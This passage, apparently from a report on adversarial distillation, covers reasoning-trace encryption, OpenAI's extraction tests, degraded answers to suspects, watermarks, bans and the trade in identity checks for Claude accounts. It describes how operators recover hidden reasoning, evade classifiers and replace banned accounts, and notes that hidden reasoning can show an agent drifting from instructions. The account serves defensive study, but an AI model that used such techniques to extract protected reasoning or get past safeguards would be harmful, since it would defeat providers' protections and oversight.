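An operator who gets past the refusals and classifiers still has to train a better model on the replies. A provider can make this harder by hiding the most valuable part of the output, or by changing the output so that a student model learns less from it.

The most valuable part of a model's output is usually the protected reasoning. The answer to a programming question may be twenty lines of working code, while the reasoning behind it also includes the approaches the model abandoned and the check that exposed a bug. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, this reasoning shows how a model divides up a problem, uses a tool or corrects a mistake. The Frontier Model Forum counts collecting it among the most urgent forms of adversarial distillation.

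OpenAI adds a safety argument. Its customers use its models for coding and for defending computer systems. A student that trains on many harmless outputs from this work may learn skills that also work for attacks, and its developer doesn't have to copy the teacher's safeguards. A classifier that only blocks harmful requests wouldn't prevent this, because the developer doesn't have to send any harmful requests.

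### One student, trained in two ways

On 20 November 2026, OpenAI published an experiment on how much the exact reasoning adds. It trained two copies of one pretrained student model on a teacher's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One copy's training data included the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other's included what users normally see, which is the final responses, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's interactions with tools.

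After the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the copy with the exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI then trained both copies further with reinforcement learning. After that, the copy with the exact reasoning was ahead only when it could use the most computing power OpenAI tested. With less, the other copy did better, according to OKDIARIO.

Some accounts make the second result sound stronger than it was. Asianet Newsable reports that the advantage persisted at higher computing budgets but omits that it reversed at lower ones. In a post on his personal blog, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) describes the exact reasoning as better after both stages.

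OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of hacking skills. The first stage supports this, but the second stage is closer to what a competing lab would do, since reinforcement learning is a normal part of building a reasoning model. The experiment also measured only the extra benefit of the exact reasoning. Both copies learned from the teacher, so the result doesn't show that the normal output is safe to share.

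### What a summary gives away

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern with much smaller models. They point out that earlier studies of these defences tested the student straight after distillation. In their experiments, students did best when reinforcement learning followed distillation, so they expect a serious attacker to use both.

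In one experiment, researchers distilled a maths model with 14 billion parameters into two copies of a Llama model with 3 billion. One copy trained on the teacher's full reasoning, and the other on approximate reasoning that a weak third model had written from summaries and final answers. The first copy performed better after distillation. After reinforcement learning, the two performed essentially the same on the two harder sets of test problems, and both did better than a student that had skipped distillation.

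The researchers then used summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For Claude and GPT, they could compare the results with training on the full reasoning, which they had extracted through a flaw since disclosed to the providers. The students from the two approaches again performed about equally well. Google had already fixed the flaw, so the researchers could not make this comparison for Gemini.

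Approximate reasoning can be enough if it helps the student model solve a problem occasionally, because reinforcement learning can then reward the correct answers. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts. The same formula gives an attacker's chance of at least one success in k attempts.

Suppose a student model has a 0.01% chance of solving a hard problem in one attempt. Over 64 attempts, its chance of a correct answer is about 0.6%, so the program can seldom reward it. If distillation raises the chance per attempt to 1%, the chance over 64 attempts becomes about 47%. The student is still unreliable, but reinforcement learning now has correct answers to reward. The copied reasoning therefore doesn't have to match the original word for word, as long as it helps the student solve hard problems occasionally.

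These experiments covered only maths and didn't attack the providers' most capable models. The researchers also could not afford reinforcement learning on student models with more than 3 billion parameters. A summary might leave out more of what matters in a long programming task, although Javaheri and colleagues expect that the summary would still reveal a lot. OpenAI studied a different subject and also found that the advantage of exact reasoning weakened after further training. The two studies suggest that summaries make copying more work but don't stop a lab that can afford reinforcement learning.

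Summaries can also leave out any memorised passwords and keys that appear in the hidden reasoning. A provider could shorten the final answers too, but a mathematician who asks for a proof needs the same steps as a lab that wants to train on it. Javaheri and colleagues think customers would then move to a competitor with more useful answers. They see a better case for withholding answers in narrow, dangerous fields, as with the cyber safeguards on Fable that frustrated Zhipu.

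### Tying the reasoning to its conversation

Encryption keeps customers from reading the reasoning that their programs send back with each request. But the provider's systems must be able to decrypt it so the model can use it to continue the conversation. In 2026, researchers and the operators of distillation campaigns got past earlier protections.

Anthropic responded with a rule it calls preserved thinking. According to its *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks that the encrypted reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if a customer's program has edited any of them. Developers can choose to have the reasoning removed instead, in which case the model answers without it and the API reports what it removed.

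On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the rule applies to API accounts created since 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation there. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the rule covers every API account.

Anthropic also limits who can reuse the reasoning. On several of its newest models, only the account that created it, or a linked account, can have the model read it. This makes it harder for a banned operator to continue with the same material from a new account. It also protects honest customers who share a transcript without realising that the encrypted part contains private information.

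OpenAI introduced similar rules with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November. If someone rewrites an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed it. Older OpenAI models, which have weaker protections, can no longer read the newer models' reasoning, according to ITHome.

These rules inconvenience some legitimate developers. A program may alter the text before the reasoning when it shortens a long conversation to save money, inserts a reminder, or changes the available tools partway through. Anthropic now offers approved ways to make these changes. It warns that dropping the reasoning instead can make the model write much more, and recommends doing so only as a temporary fix.

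O'Shei objects more broadly to hiding reasoning that customers pay for. When an AI agent works by itself for hours, its reasoning may contain the first sign that it has stopped following instructions, and a customer who can't read it may notice too late. A summary helps only if it includes that sign. His objection is less relevant to preserved thinking, because Anthropic had already encrypted the reasoning. But encryption does have this drawback, and it affects every customer, not just suspicious ones.

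The companies also try to stop the model from revealing its reasoning in its replies. OpenAI trains its models to recognise and refuse extraction attempts while still explaining their answers. Input classifiers look for such attempts, and output classifiers look for leaked reasoning, including in data the model sends to other tools. KultureGeek reports that internal and external testers attacked Anthropic's classifiers and that the company fixed the weaknesses they found.

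### OpenAI's test of its new protections

In its automated test of these protections, OpenAI had six attacker models try to recover reasoning from an earlier request and, separately, from the current one.

| Target of the attack | Average success, GPT-6 Astra | Average success, GPT-6.2 Astra | Reduction (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% | 270-fold |
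| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | about 25-fold |

OpenAI designed and ran the test. It compared the older model under its original safeguards with the newer model under updated ones, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the model's training, the classifiers or the API rules. The API rules may explain why the first attack became so much less successful, because the model can't reveal earlier reasoning if the API has discarded it. Reasoning from the current request has to be available while the model works, so its protection depends more on refusals and classifiers.

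The averages combine results from all six attackers. If each attacker counted equally, five could have failed every time against GPT-6.2 Astra while the sixth recovered earlier reasoning in 1.2% of its attacks and current reasoning in 5.4%. A real operator would use the best attacker. An average can also be low when one technique works reliably and hundreds of others never do, and a lab preparing a large campaign would look for that one technique.

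OKDIARIO describes the rates as how often the attacks worked, but it's unclear whether an attack was one request or a longer search. If it was one request, an operator who wanted 5,000 pieces of reasoning would have needed about 9,300 requests at the old success rate of 54%. (Researchers in Shanghai used about 5,000 answers from o1 in their distillation study.) The current reasoning is now the easier target, with a success rate of 0.9%, so the operator would need about 556,000 requests. Alibaba's campaign could have sent that many in less than five hours at its peak, but about 551,000 of them would fail, which would give the provider far more evidence than before.

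The test also covers only hidden reasoning. It doesn't measure how much a student model could learn from GPT-6.2 Astra's summaries and answers, which any customer can still get.

### Anthropic's estimate

In its post of 12 October, Anthropic estimated a 90% to 99% reduction in the number of reasoning tokens that distillers managed to extract. These tokens are the words and parts of words in the hidden reasoning. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic says the number is now "10 to 100 times lower", which is the same claim, since a tenfold drop is a 90% reduction and a hundredfold drop is a 99% reduction. News reports often describe the estimate less precisely, as a reduction in the data that distillers harvest.

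The range is wide enough that an operator who used to extract 100 million tokens could still get ten million, or only one million. The estimate also doesn't mean that labs' models learn 90% to 99% less. If summaries and ordinary answers are nearly as useful after reinforcement learning, as Javaheri and colleagues found, the effect on the finished models could be much smaller.

KultureGeek notes that the figure comes from Anthropic's measurements on its own platform, not from an independent audit. Anthropic compares the robustness of the new safeguards with its protections against bioweapons. That comparison is not entirely reassuring, because UK AISI's automated search got past an earlier version of the bioweapons protections. The company admits that it doesn't know how long the defences will withstand new techniques, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude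 de ses copieurs*. It also says it gave up trillions of tokens of paid traffic to fight distillation, which suggests it blocked a lot of traffic but doesn't show how much of that traffic was distillation.

If Chinese labs did turn to OpenAI instead, they may have found an easier target. IBTimes UK cites anonymous claims that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra for their latest models, though no public technical evidence confirms this. OpenAI's own attackers recovered Astra's earlier reasoning 54% of the time. OpenAI says it is now adding some of the newer protections to Astra too.

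### Giving suspects worse answers

The measures in the September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI go further, because customers aren't supposed to notice them. According to Help Net Security, the agencies suggest that providers vary their answers to suspected distillers, limit the depth of their reasoning, reach correct answers by different routes or make the style inconsistent. Providers could also send suspects' requests to a less capable model without telling the customer. Once a provider has confirmed a malicious campaign, the agencies say it can secretly alter its responses.

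Secrecy helps the provider because an operator who receives an error message or loses an account knows to try something else. If the answers are instead plausible but inferior, the operator may keep collecting them for weeks and then waste a training run on them.

But secrecy also prevents innocent customers from correcting a mistake, whereas a customer whose account is closed can at least appeal. On the quiet day in the earlier example, nine out of ten flags were wrong even at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A provider that secretly sent all flagged requests to a weaker model would mostly be cheating innocent customers. A company might choose the wrong supplier because it unknowingly tested the weaker model, or a programmer might spend days looking for a fault in their own software.

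The provider would also be acting much like the resellers that charge for one model and deliver another, and could mislead researchers in the same way. The agencies advise telling AI safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model's behaviour changes. This would protect the evaluators the provider knows about, but many researchers use ordinary accounts, and some in China use resellers.

Even a correctly identified campaign can include requests from innocent people. When Moonshot and DeepSeek relayed their customers' requests to Claude, those customers were waiting for real answers. If Anthropic had deliberately put errors into the replies, an engineer who had never heard of the campaign might have deployed faulty code. Slightly shallower reasoning would do less harm than false information, but these customers would have no way of knowing about either. Deliberate errors therefore seem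 hard to justify against any campaign that might include relayed requests. A provider could refuse the requests instead, but that would alert the operator that the campaign had been detected.

### Why altered answers may not work

The agencies reported that the accused companies check for changes in a model's behaviour, so a provider that spoils enough answers to make the data less useful risks being noticed. Suppose it spoils one answer in ten on problems that the model would otherwise always solve. A lab that tests 50 such problems has a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer. If the provider spoils only one in 1,000, that chance falls to about 5%, but 99.9% of the lab's training data is still good.

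In maths and programming, a lab can often check each answer automatically and discard the wrong ones. Wrong answers would do more damage where checking is slow, such as in legal work, but they would also be more dangerous there to a customer who was wrongly suspected.

Researchers have looked for subtler changes that leave the answer useful to a person but hinder a student model trained on it. The best-known method, antidistillation sampling, changes how the teacher model samples words. Javaheri and colleagues tested three strengths of it on a student with half a billion parameters. These reduced the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three seemed to work right after distillation. After reinforcement learning, however, students trained on the two milder versions almost matched one trained on unaltered output and outperformed one that had skipped distillation. Only the strongest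 version caused lasting damage, mainly because the teacher itself performed so badly.

Even a 10% loss of performance would be too much for most commercial products, so this method would hurt customers before it seriously hindered a determined lab. In its abstract, *Protecting the Trace* also criticises existing methods for needing heavy extra training or access to a stand-in for the attacker's student model.

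*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It uses a language model with simple instructions to rewrite the teacher's reasoning before anyone sees it. This made the reasoning much less useful for training a student model, while the teacher's performance stayed the same or improved. But this defence, too, may fail once the student receives further training, since Javaheri and colleagues know of no earlier study that included reinforcement learning after distillation.

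Attackers can also adapt during distillation. *The Distillation Game* compares passive students, which train on whatever they receive, with adaptive ones, which respond to the defence. On two sets of maths problems, adaptive students recovered substantially more of the teacher's ability than the usual passive tests had suggested. Defences that need a lot of computation also lost much of their apparent advantage over one that needs little. Testing altered answers only on passive students can therefore overstate how well they protect a model, just as testing classifiers only against fixed attacks can.

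The agencies also mention differential privacy, which adds controlled random noise to outputs. It is usually used to hide whether a particular person's record is in a dataset. A model's skill is harder to hide because it shows in every good answer, so enough noise to conceal it would probably spoil the answers. The agencies accept that stronger protection can make a model less accurate, and suggest combining differential privacy with other measures.

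### Watermarks and other traces

A provider can also watermark its outputs so that a student model trained on them learns the watermark. This could later help show where the student's training data came from, but it doesn't make the outputs less useful.

In a simple version, the provider secretly divides words into two groups of equal frequency and nudges the teacher towards one of them. Ordinary text would contain about 500 words from the preferred group in every 1,000. If a suspected student uses 550, the excess is about 3.2 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce one that large in roughly one text in 1,300. A provider that tested 1,300 unrelated models could therefore expect one false match. Longer samples give much stronger evidence. At the same rate of 55%, the count in a 10,000-word sample would be ten standard deviations above the expected number. These calculations treat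 words as independent of one another, which they are not in real text.

Trace rewriting can embed watermarks in a model's reasoning, and these were reliably detectable in student models trained on that reasoning, with essentially no false alarms. Even a small false-alarm rate would let an accused company dismiss a match as chance. A dependable watermark could help test denials such as Moonshot's about Kimi K3.

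A lab may remove a watermark without looking for it. Javaheri and colleagues note that subtle patterns in text often disappear when someone rephrases it, and Zhipu sent its captured reasoning back through Claude for cleaning. Reinforcement learning may weaken the pattern further, because it rewards correct answers rather than the teacher model's wording.

Even without a watermark, a student model can resemble its teacher in style or make the same unusual mistakes. IBTimes UK points out that similar outputs alone don't prove that one company trained on another's responses. Two models may have learned from the same public text, which now includes a great deal of AI writing. Even a perfect watermark would identify only the source of the text, not who extracted it. SenseTime, for example, allegedly bought recorded conversations with Claude from data vendors, so a match in one of its models would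 not show that it had run the accounts that collected them.

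## Do identity checks, rate limits and bans make probing too expensive?

A provider that can't stop every attack can still make attempts expensive by closing attackers' accounts and making new ones harder to get. Whether this deters anyone depends on how many attempts an attacker can make before an account is closed, how much a replacement costs and how much the attacker can spend.

### The price of an attempt

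Suppose the provider flags each attempt with probability d and closes an account at its kth flag. An account then lasts for k/d attempts on average, so n attempts use up about

n × d / k

accounts. The lab that tested ways of extracting Claude's reasoning made about 12,000 attempts. If the provider flagged half of them (d = 0.5) and closed each account at its fifth flag (k = 5), an account would last about ten attempts and the lab would need 1,200 accounts. The values of d and k are invented, but the prices of accounts are public.

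In December 2026, Cheng, a technology journalist in Hong Kong, wrote an investigation for the newsletter ChinaTalk into the sale of Claude accounts to buyers in China. *Claude實名驗證催生灰色產業 帳號商疑赴印尼農村找大媽刷臉註冊*, a report by the Hong Kong news outlet HK01, gives prices from a Chinese forum. The table applies some of these asking prices to 1,200 accounts, converting yuan at about the rate Cheng uses.

| What the buyer gets | Asking price | Source | Cost for 1,200 (arithmetic) |
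|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check, cheapest offer | 65 yuan (about $10) | Cheng | about $12,000 |
| Identity check, another shop | $20 | Cheng | $24,000 |
| Account with a Pro subscription | 350 yuan (about $53) | HK01 | about $63,000 |
| Account with the larger Max subscription | 1,250 yuan (about $190) | Cheng | about $228,000 |

At $20 per account, each attempt costs $2. If one attempt in 2,000 succeeds, the attacker pays about $4,000 per success. A classifier that halves the success rate doubles that cost, so bans make every other safeguard more costly to get past. If Anthropic is right that its new defences cut extraction by 90% to 99%, an operator who spends the same amount on accounts pays 10 to 100 times as much for each piece of reasoning extracted.

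Bans can make an automated search much more expensive. UK AISI's search against Anthropic's classifiers cost $330 in requests, using accounts that were exempt from bans. An attacker without that exemption would need 13,200 accounts, according to the earlier estimate. At $20 each, those accounts would cost $264,000, or 800 times as much as the requests.

These figures assume that the provider closes an account the moment it reaches the limit. If the account sends 100 requests an hour and the provider takes two hours to act, the attacker gets at least 200 attempts instead of ten, and the price per attempt falls from $2 to ten cents or less.

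The rule would also eventually close every busy account. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, a business that sends 1,000 harmless requests a day would get its fifth flag after about five days. A provider therefore has to let flags expire or compare them with the account's total traffic. Either change also helps an attacker whose accounts mix attacks with ordinary work.

### Closing a whole network

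The price rises much faster if the provider can link accounts and close them together. Suppose an attacker runs networks of 1,000 accounts, and the provider closes a whole network once its accounts have collected 50 flags between them. Each network then lasts for about 100 attempts, so 12,000 attempts use up 120 networks, or 120,000 accounts. At $20 each, that is $2.4 million instead of $24,000. Most of that money is spent on accounts that the provider closes before they send any attacks.

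This works only if the provider finds the links between accounts. If the attacker splits the accounts into groups of ten that the provider can't connect to each other, 50 flags close only ten accounts and the total is back to 1,200. Separate groups are harder to run, because the attacker can't reuse payment cards and network addresses across them. A large operator can also keep accounts in reserve, as Alibaba did with its second pool.

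Once OpenAI has confirmed a violation, it acts against all the linked accounts, according to OKDIARIO. In 2026 it has acted against between thousands and tens of thousands of accounts a week for unauthorised distillation. If operators had to replace 10,000 accounts a week at $20 each, the price of passing one of Anthropic's identity checks, they would pay about $10 million a year in total. The real cost is probably lower, because many of the accounts OpenAI closed may never have faced an identity check.

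The weekly count is better evidence of OpenAI's effort than of its success. If bans made distillation too expensive, the number of accounts to close should eventually fall, but Asianet Newsable reports that the pace increased significantly over the summer. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but some operators evidently still found it worthwhile to open new accounts.

### Rate limits

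A rate limit caps the number of requests an account can send in a given time. It stops one account from running a large search and limits what a thief can do with one stolen key. But an operator who wants more traffic only needs more accounts, since N accounts limited to r requests a day each can send N × r in total.

On the busiest days of the July campaign against OpenAI, users averaged only about two matching requests each. A rate limit low enough to stop them would also block ordinary people who use a chatbot only occasionally. OpenAI instead banned or restricted the fraudulent accounts and tightened its sign-up controls, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

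Google faces the same problem on a larger scale. Some coordinated campaigns against it have exceeded 100 million prompts, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Distillation Reports Add New Context To SERP Poisoning*, which summarises a September 2026 Google report. The attackers rotated their queries across thousands of stolen credentials and fraudulent accounts.

Rate limits are more useful when accounts are expensive. With a limit of 100 exchanges a day, Alibaba's campaign would have needed about 30,000 accounts at its peak instead of about 3,500. At $20 each, the extra accounts would have cost roughly half a million dollars.

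Such a limit would also affect people who simply use a model a lot. Xiaopai Liu, who runs an AI image generator company with four employees, told Cheng that he usually needs the allowance of six or seven Max accounts for his own work. He is in China, so Anthropic would not accept him as a customer anyway, but a heavy user in a supported country might also open several accounts and so look like the operator of a small account network.

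### Identity checks and the people who pass them for others

An identity check is meant to limit how many accounts one person can open, since each person has only one face and few passports. According to HK01, Anthropic asks some users for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and doesn't accept screenshots or electronic documents. In *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, an Anthropic spokesperson describes identity verification as one of several evolving detection systems.

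Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers, and a check is a milder response to a false alarm than a ban. In the earlier example of a provider with ten million accounts, the five-flag rule picked out 1,200 attackers and about 830 security researchers. If the provider asked all of them for identification instead of closing their accounts, the researchers could stay, but so could any attacker who found someone else to take the check.

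In Indonesia, where Anthropic offers Claude, resellers pay people to do this. Cheng spoke to a 24-year-old he calls Victoria. She opened an account and bought a subscription with an email address and payment card that the brokers supplied. She earned 16,000 rupiah (about $1), which she put at 3% of her monthly income. Azwa, a university student, recruited about 20 other people. For each completed job, she kept 20,000 rupiah and the recruit got 30,000, a total of about $3. Neither woman knew who would use the accounts.

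If each person opened one account, finding enough people to open and verify 1,200 accounts would take 60 recruiters as active as Azwa was. At her rates, those people would earn about $2,000 in total, or less than $2 each. Most of the $20 that one shop charges for verification therefore probably goes to intermediaries or covers failed attempts. If Indonesians demanded twice as much, the buyer's price might rise by only a few dollars.

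Some brokers had already paid people to pass identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges and used the same contacts for Claude. One of them, Maoli, told Cheng that individuals order one or two accounts from him, while operators of proxies and account pools order batches at a negotiated rate. The largest buyers, who are the most important to deter, therefore pay the least per account.

Cheng compares a 2024 offer of 30,000 rupiah for a cryptocurrency check with the 600 yuan, about $90, that a Beijing investor paid for someone's identity documents in 2019. The 2024 figure is about 98% lower, but this exaggerates the fall in price, because the 2024 figure is a worker's pay and the 2019 figure is what a customer paid. Customers now pay $10 to $20 for a Claude check, which is a fairer comparison and 78% to 89% below the 2019 price. The services still differ, so this is only a rough sign that the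 trade has become cheaper.

The checks do cause failures. Azwa said that some of the payment cards didn't work and that a job ended if the person failed a face check. One seller warned that Anthropic might ban an account immediately after it passed, and that there would be no refund. The forum sellers in HK01's report guaranteed the first login but didn't cover bans. Macheng Shen, an independent AI researcher, paid 1,250 yuan for a Max account but never got into it because someone had already changed the password. He was still waiting for his refund when Cheng wrote.

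The price of a useful account is the asking price divided by the share of accounts that work long enough to be useful. At $20 per identity check, a useful account costs $40 if half the accounts survive and $200 if one in ten does. The survival rate matters more to the attacker's costs than the exact fee, but nobody has published it, and Cheng found no data on how long rented accounts last.

It's also unclear how large the trade is. Siberaman, an Indonesian publication, counted 28 offers from 16 online sellers on 8 November, but an advertisement doesn't prove a sale. Cheng matched a seller's video of a 1,500-kilometre recruiting trip to a place in East Java, which supports the claim that the team travelled there. HK01 notes that the photographs don't prove the deals went through, and that nothing connects the sellers with the Chinese labs Anthropic has accused.

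A similar trade reportedly exists in Russia, where Claude is also unavailable. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* gives a price of 4,000 to 5,000 roubles and says intermediaries recruit workers from Central Asia on building sites. Its only source is a Telegram channel, so the evidence is weak.

### What different attackers can afford

A charge of a few dollars per attempt is probably enough to stop an automated search by an amateur who is curious about jailbreaks, or by a small-time fraudster who could use a free model instead. Identity checks and bans may work well against such people, even though a determined buyer can get around both.

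A criminal group that expects a large ransom can afford $24,000. It may not have to pay if it uses stolen keys, because they give it access to real customers' accounts. Identity checks at sign-up don't prevent this, since the account owners have already passed them. The provider can still cancel a stolen key when it notices the misuse, so the group's costs depend on how quickly it can steal another.

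Labs and states can afford much more. If Alibaba had paid $20 for each of the nearly 5,000 accounts in its first pool, the total would be about $100,000, or less than a tenth of a cent for each of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic counted. Better-funded buyers may not need personal accounts. Resellers have set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon Web Services, according to DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage*, which relays reports by The Chosun and The Information. A company costs more to set up than a personal account, but one contract can carry far more traffic.

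An intelligence service could probably pay even the $2.4 million in the network example if it wanted a particular capability badly enough. It might worry more about exposure, since a provider that links the network's accounts and closes them can uncover payment routes, front companies and the questions the service was asking. A ban that also identifies the operator is therefore a stronger deterrent to a state than one that only costs it money.

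Delay matters to all of these attackers because the provider may fix the weakness that a jailbreak or extraction technique relies on. An attacker who has to wait a week for new accounts may find that the technique no longer works.

### Trusted access

Providers also use identity checks to give verified users capabilities withheld from everyone else, an arrangement called trusted access. This matters most in cybersecurity, where a classifier often can't distinguish a defender's request from an intruder's.

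OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and added tiers in April for people who authenticate themselves as defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". The programme is now called Daybreak.

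Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security skills and its planned defensive work. Approval isn't automatic, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, and OpenAI also considers the risks and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Individuals go through government ID and know-your-customer checks similar to a bank's, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

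Approved individuals also need a paid plan, stricter login settings and a hardware security key, a small device that confirms who is signing in. Biometric Update says the requirement starts on 1 September 2026, while OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* gives existing users until 1 October to comply. Those who don't comply return to standard access. The hardware key makes sense because a verified defender's account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. But the key protects the login, and an attacker who copies an API key from an approved company may not need to log in.

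Approval relaxes the safeguards only for the users or API projects that an administrator enables. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user switches on reduced refusals for a request and may work only on systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI can verify a user's name far more easily than their right to test a system.

The most capable models have further limits. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted the strongest cyber tools of GPT-6 Astra after deciding that the model posed a "critical" cybersecurity risk. When the system flags an action in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review it, while in the API the task stops. A person is usually present to do the review in ChatGPT or Codex, but an API task may be run by a program, and the review would be pointless if that program could approve its own flagged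 actions.

Anthropic argues that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced capabilities in biology. It bases this on the case of the scientists at state-affiliated institutions. Its classifiers did little to hinder two of their projects. The classifiers are meant to stop novices from making known weapons, and these researchers were studying new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. Anthropic concludes that a provider needs information about the account and the institution, and must keep enough data to recognise misuse.

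Identity checks would have changed the case of the life scientists' platform, which hid its users' location and used a service that kept no data. But a scientist at a military institute can pass an identity check truthfully and still do dangerous work. The provider has to decide which institutions to trust, and a research programme's purpose can change after approval.

Even so, trusted access makes bans easier to justify. If the security researchers in the five-flag example have verified accounts with their own rules, the provider can treat flags on other accounts more strictly. The stricter treatment hurts researchers who can't get approval, perhaps because they work alone, have no record of defensive work or live in a country the provider doesn't serve.

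### What honest users pay

Users who take an identity check must trust the provider with a passport or a photo of their face. The Indonesians who verify accounts for others take a larger risk, because their details go to brokers they may never meet. If a buyer uses Victoria's account for fraud, investigators may trace it to her first.

Country restrictions affect people regardless of how they intend to use the model. Anthropic doesn't serve mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau, and its policy of 12 November sets out the restrictions in more detail and bans unauthorised resale. Life.ru reports that Russians, including some paying subscribers who lived permanently abroad, began complaining in late October that Anthropic had blocked them after passport checks. If that is accurate, they lost their accounts because they identified themselves truthfully, while a buyer using someone else's documents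 might have kept one.

The restrictions also change which model people choose. Liu has lost nearly 20 Claude accounts to bans and for a while replaced each one. After Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, he added three Gemini accounts and said that if he lost another Claude account, he might spend the money on Gemini instead. He saw bans as a good reason to leave only once a competitor's model was good enough.

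Some businesses say OpenAI banned them by mistake. *False "Distillation" claim on account with no response*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, says the company closed a customer's account used for database reports and image analysis, then closed a second account for "Recidivism". The customer had noticed $100 of unexpected use a week before the first ban and replaced the key, so requests from someone who stole the key may have triggered that ban. Yobelock writes in *Account Banned for "Distillation"* that the ban followed more than 100 automated tests of marketing text, some run on OpenAI's own testing platform, and that more than two weeks had passed without useful help. The developer of a chat app writes in *Account Deactivation* that an appeal had gone unanswered for four days.

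Nobody has verified these claims, and someone who had been distilling could write the same post. They are still plausible, because automated tests and apps that forward many people's questions can resemble distillation. If OpenAI closed 10,000 accounts a week and was wrong about 1% of them, it would cut off 100 honest customers a week, more than 5,000 a year. Closing whole networks of accounts would cut off more honest customers if OpenAI mistakenly linked them to one.

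Faster appeals would reduce this harm without making attacks much cheaper. A real business may lose income every day it waits, and it can support its appeal by showing its product, its customers and the code that sends its requests. An operator with thousands of replaceable accounts would have to invent that evidence for each one.

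## What can providers and governments do together?

If only one provider improves its safeguards, attackers may simply move to another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt to extract a piece of a model's reasoning costs two cents. If attempts succeed 1% of the time at provider A, 10% at B and 50% at C, one success costs $2 at A, 20 cents at B and 4 cents at C. If A makes its safeguards ten times better, the attacker still pays 4 cents at C. If C instead matches A's current safeguards, the attacker moves to B and pays 20 cents. The cost rises to $2 only if B matches them too.

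The example assumes all three models are equally worth copying. A lab may pay more to copy a better model, so the strictest provider can still be a target if it has the best one.

### Two changes of target

According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up on copying Fable's hacking skills before it released GLM 5.3 and switched to two models whose safeguards its researchers judged weaker. The researchers had turned public collections of software flaws into hacking exercises. They took the solutions from another American lab's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them.

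Opus 4.6 is also Anthropic's model, so part of the move happened within one company. A provider that protects its newest model but keeps selling older ones with weaker safeguards leaves attackers an alternative.

In the other, more recent case, The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported on 3 December 2026 that Chinese developers were rushing to distil Google's latest models. An account of that report in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, *美媒：中国企业转向蒸馏Gemini模型 谷歌将加强防堵*, identified the targets as Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon. Google's AI lab, DeepMind, had noticed a surge in demand that looked like distillation, and was closing suspicious accounts and preparing further defences.

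All of this comes from unnamed sources, and unwire.hk's *傳中國 AI 企業轉向蒸餾 Gemini 4 Google 據報停用可疑帳戶* (2026) notes that nobody has independently confirmed which companies took part or how many accounts Google closed. The timing also allows another explanation. Google opened Carbon to a wider public on 10 November and began releasing Neon on 18 November, and labs may want the newest model regardless of its safeguards, as MiniMax did when it switched to a new Claude model.

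The Zhipu case is clearer because Anthropic describes the failed attempt as well as the switch. But Anthropic benefits from an account in which its safeguards worked better than a competitor's.

Moving attackers elsewhere can still have some value. According to unwire.hk, developers told The Information that they had gained little from Gemini 4 so far. Lianhe Zaobao adds that stronger defences and tighter American limits on chip exports have together disrupted some Chinese labs' release plans.

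### What companies can tell each other

Sometimes a company other than the API provider notices a campaign first. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers noticed people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security, an online journal on law and security.

Companies can most easily share indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses that another company can search for in its own records. They could also share payment patterns and the structure of suspicious prompts. Addresses go out of date quickly because an operator can rent new ones. Payment patterns may last longer, since replacing hundreds of cards takes money and effort. A prompt structure can be useful as long as an operator sends the same instruction to several providers, as Alibaba might have done with the fixed text it added to every request to Claude.

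MiniMax's alleged proxy service sold access to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so each provider would have had its own payment and account records for the service. If the two providers compared these records, a detail that means little in one set might help identify the owner.

Companies also have to decide who gets the information. Anyone can use a public list to check their own systems, but the operators can read it too. When Anthropic reported on the network of fake dating apps, it published the domains and a network address that it believed the operators controlled. It privately gave Apple and Google the details relevant to their app stores, and told other AI labs how the operators had used their models.

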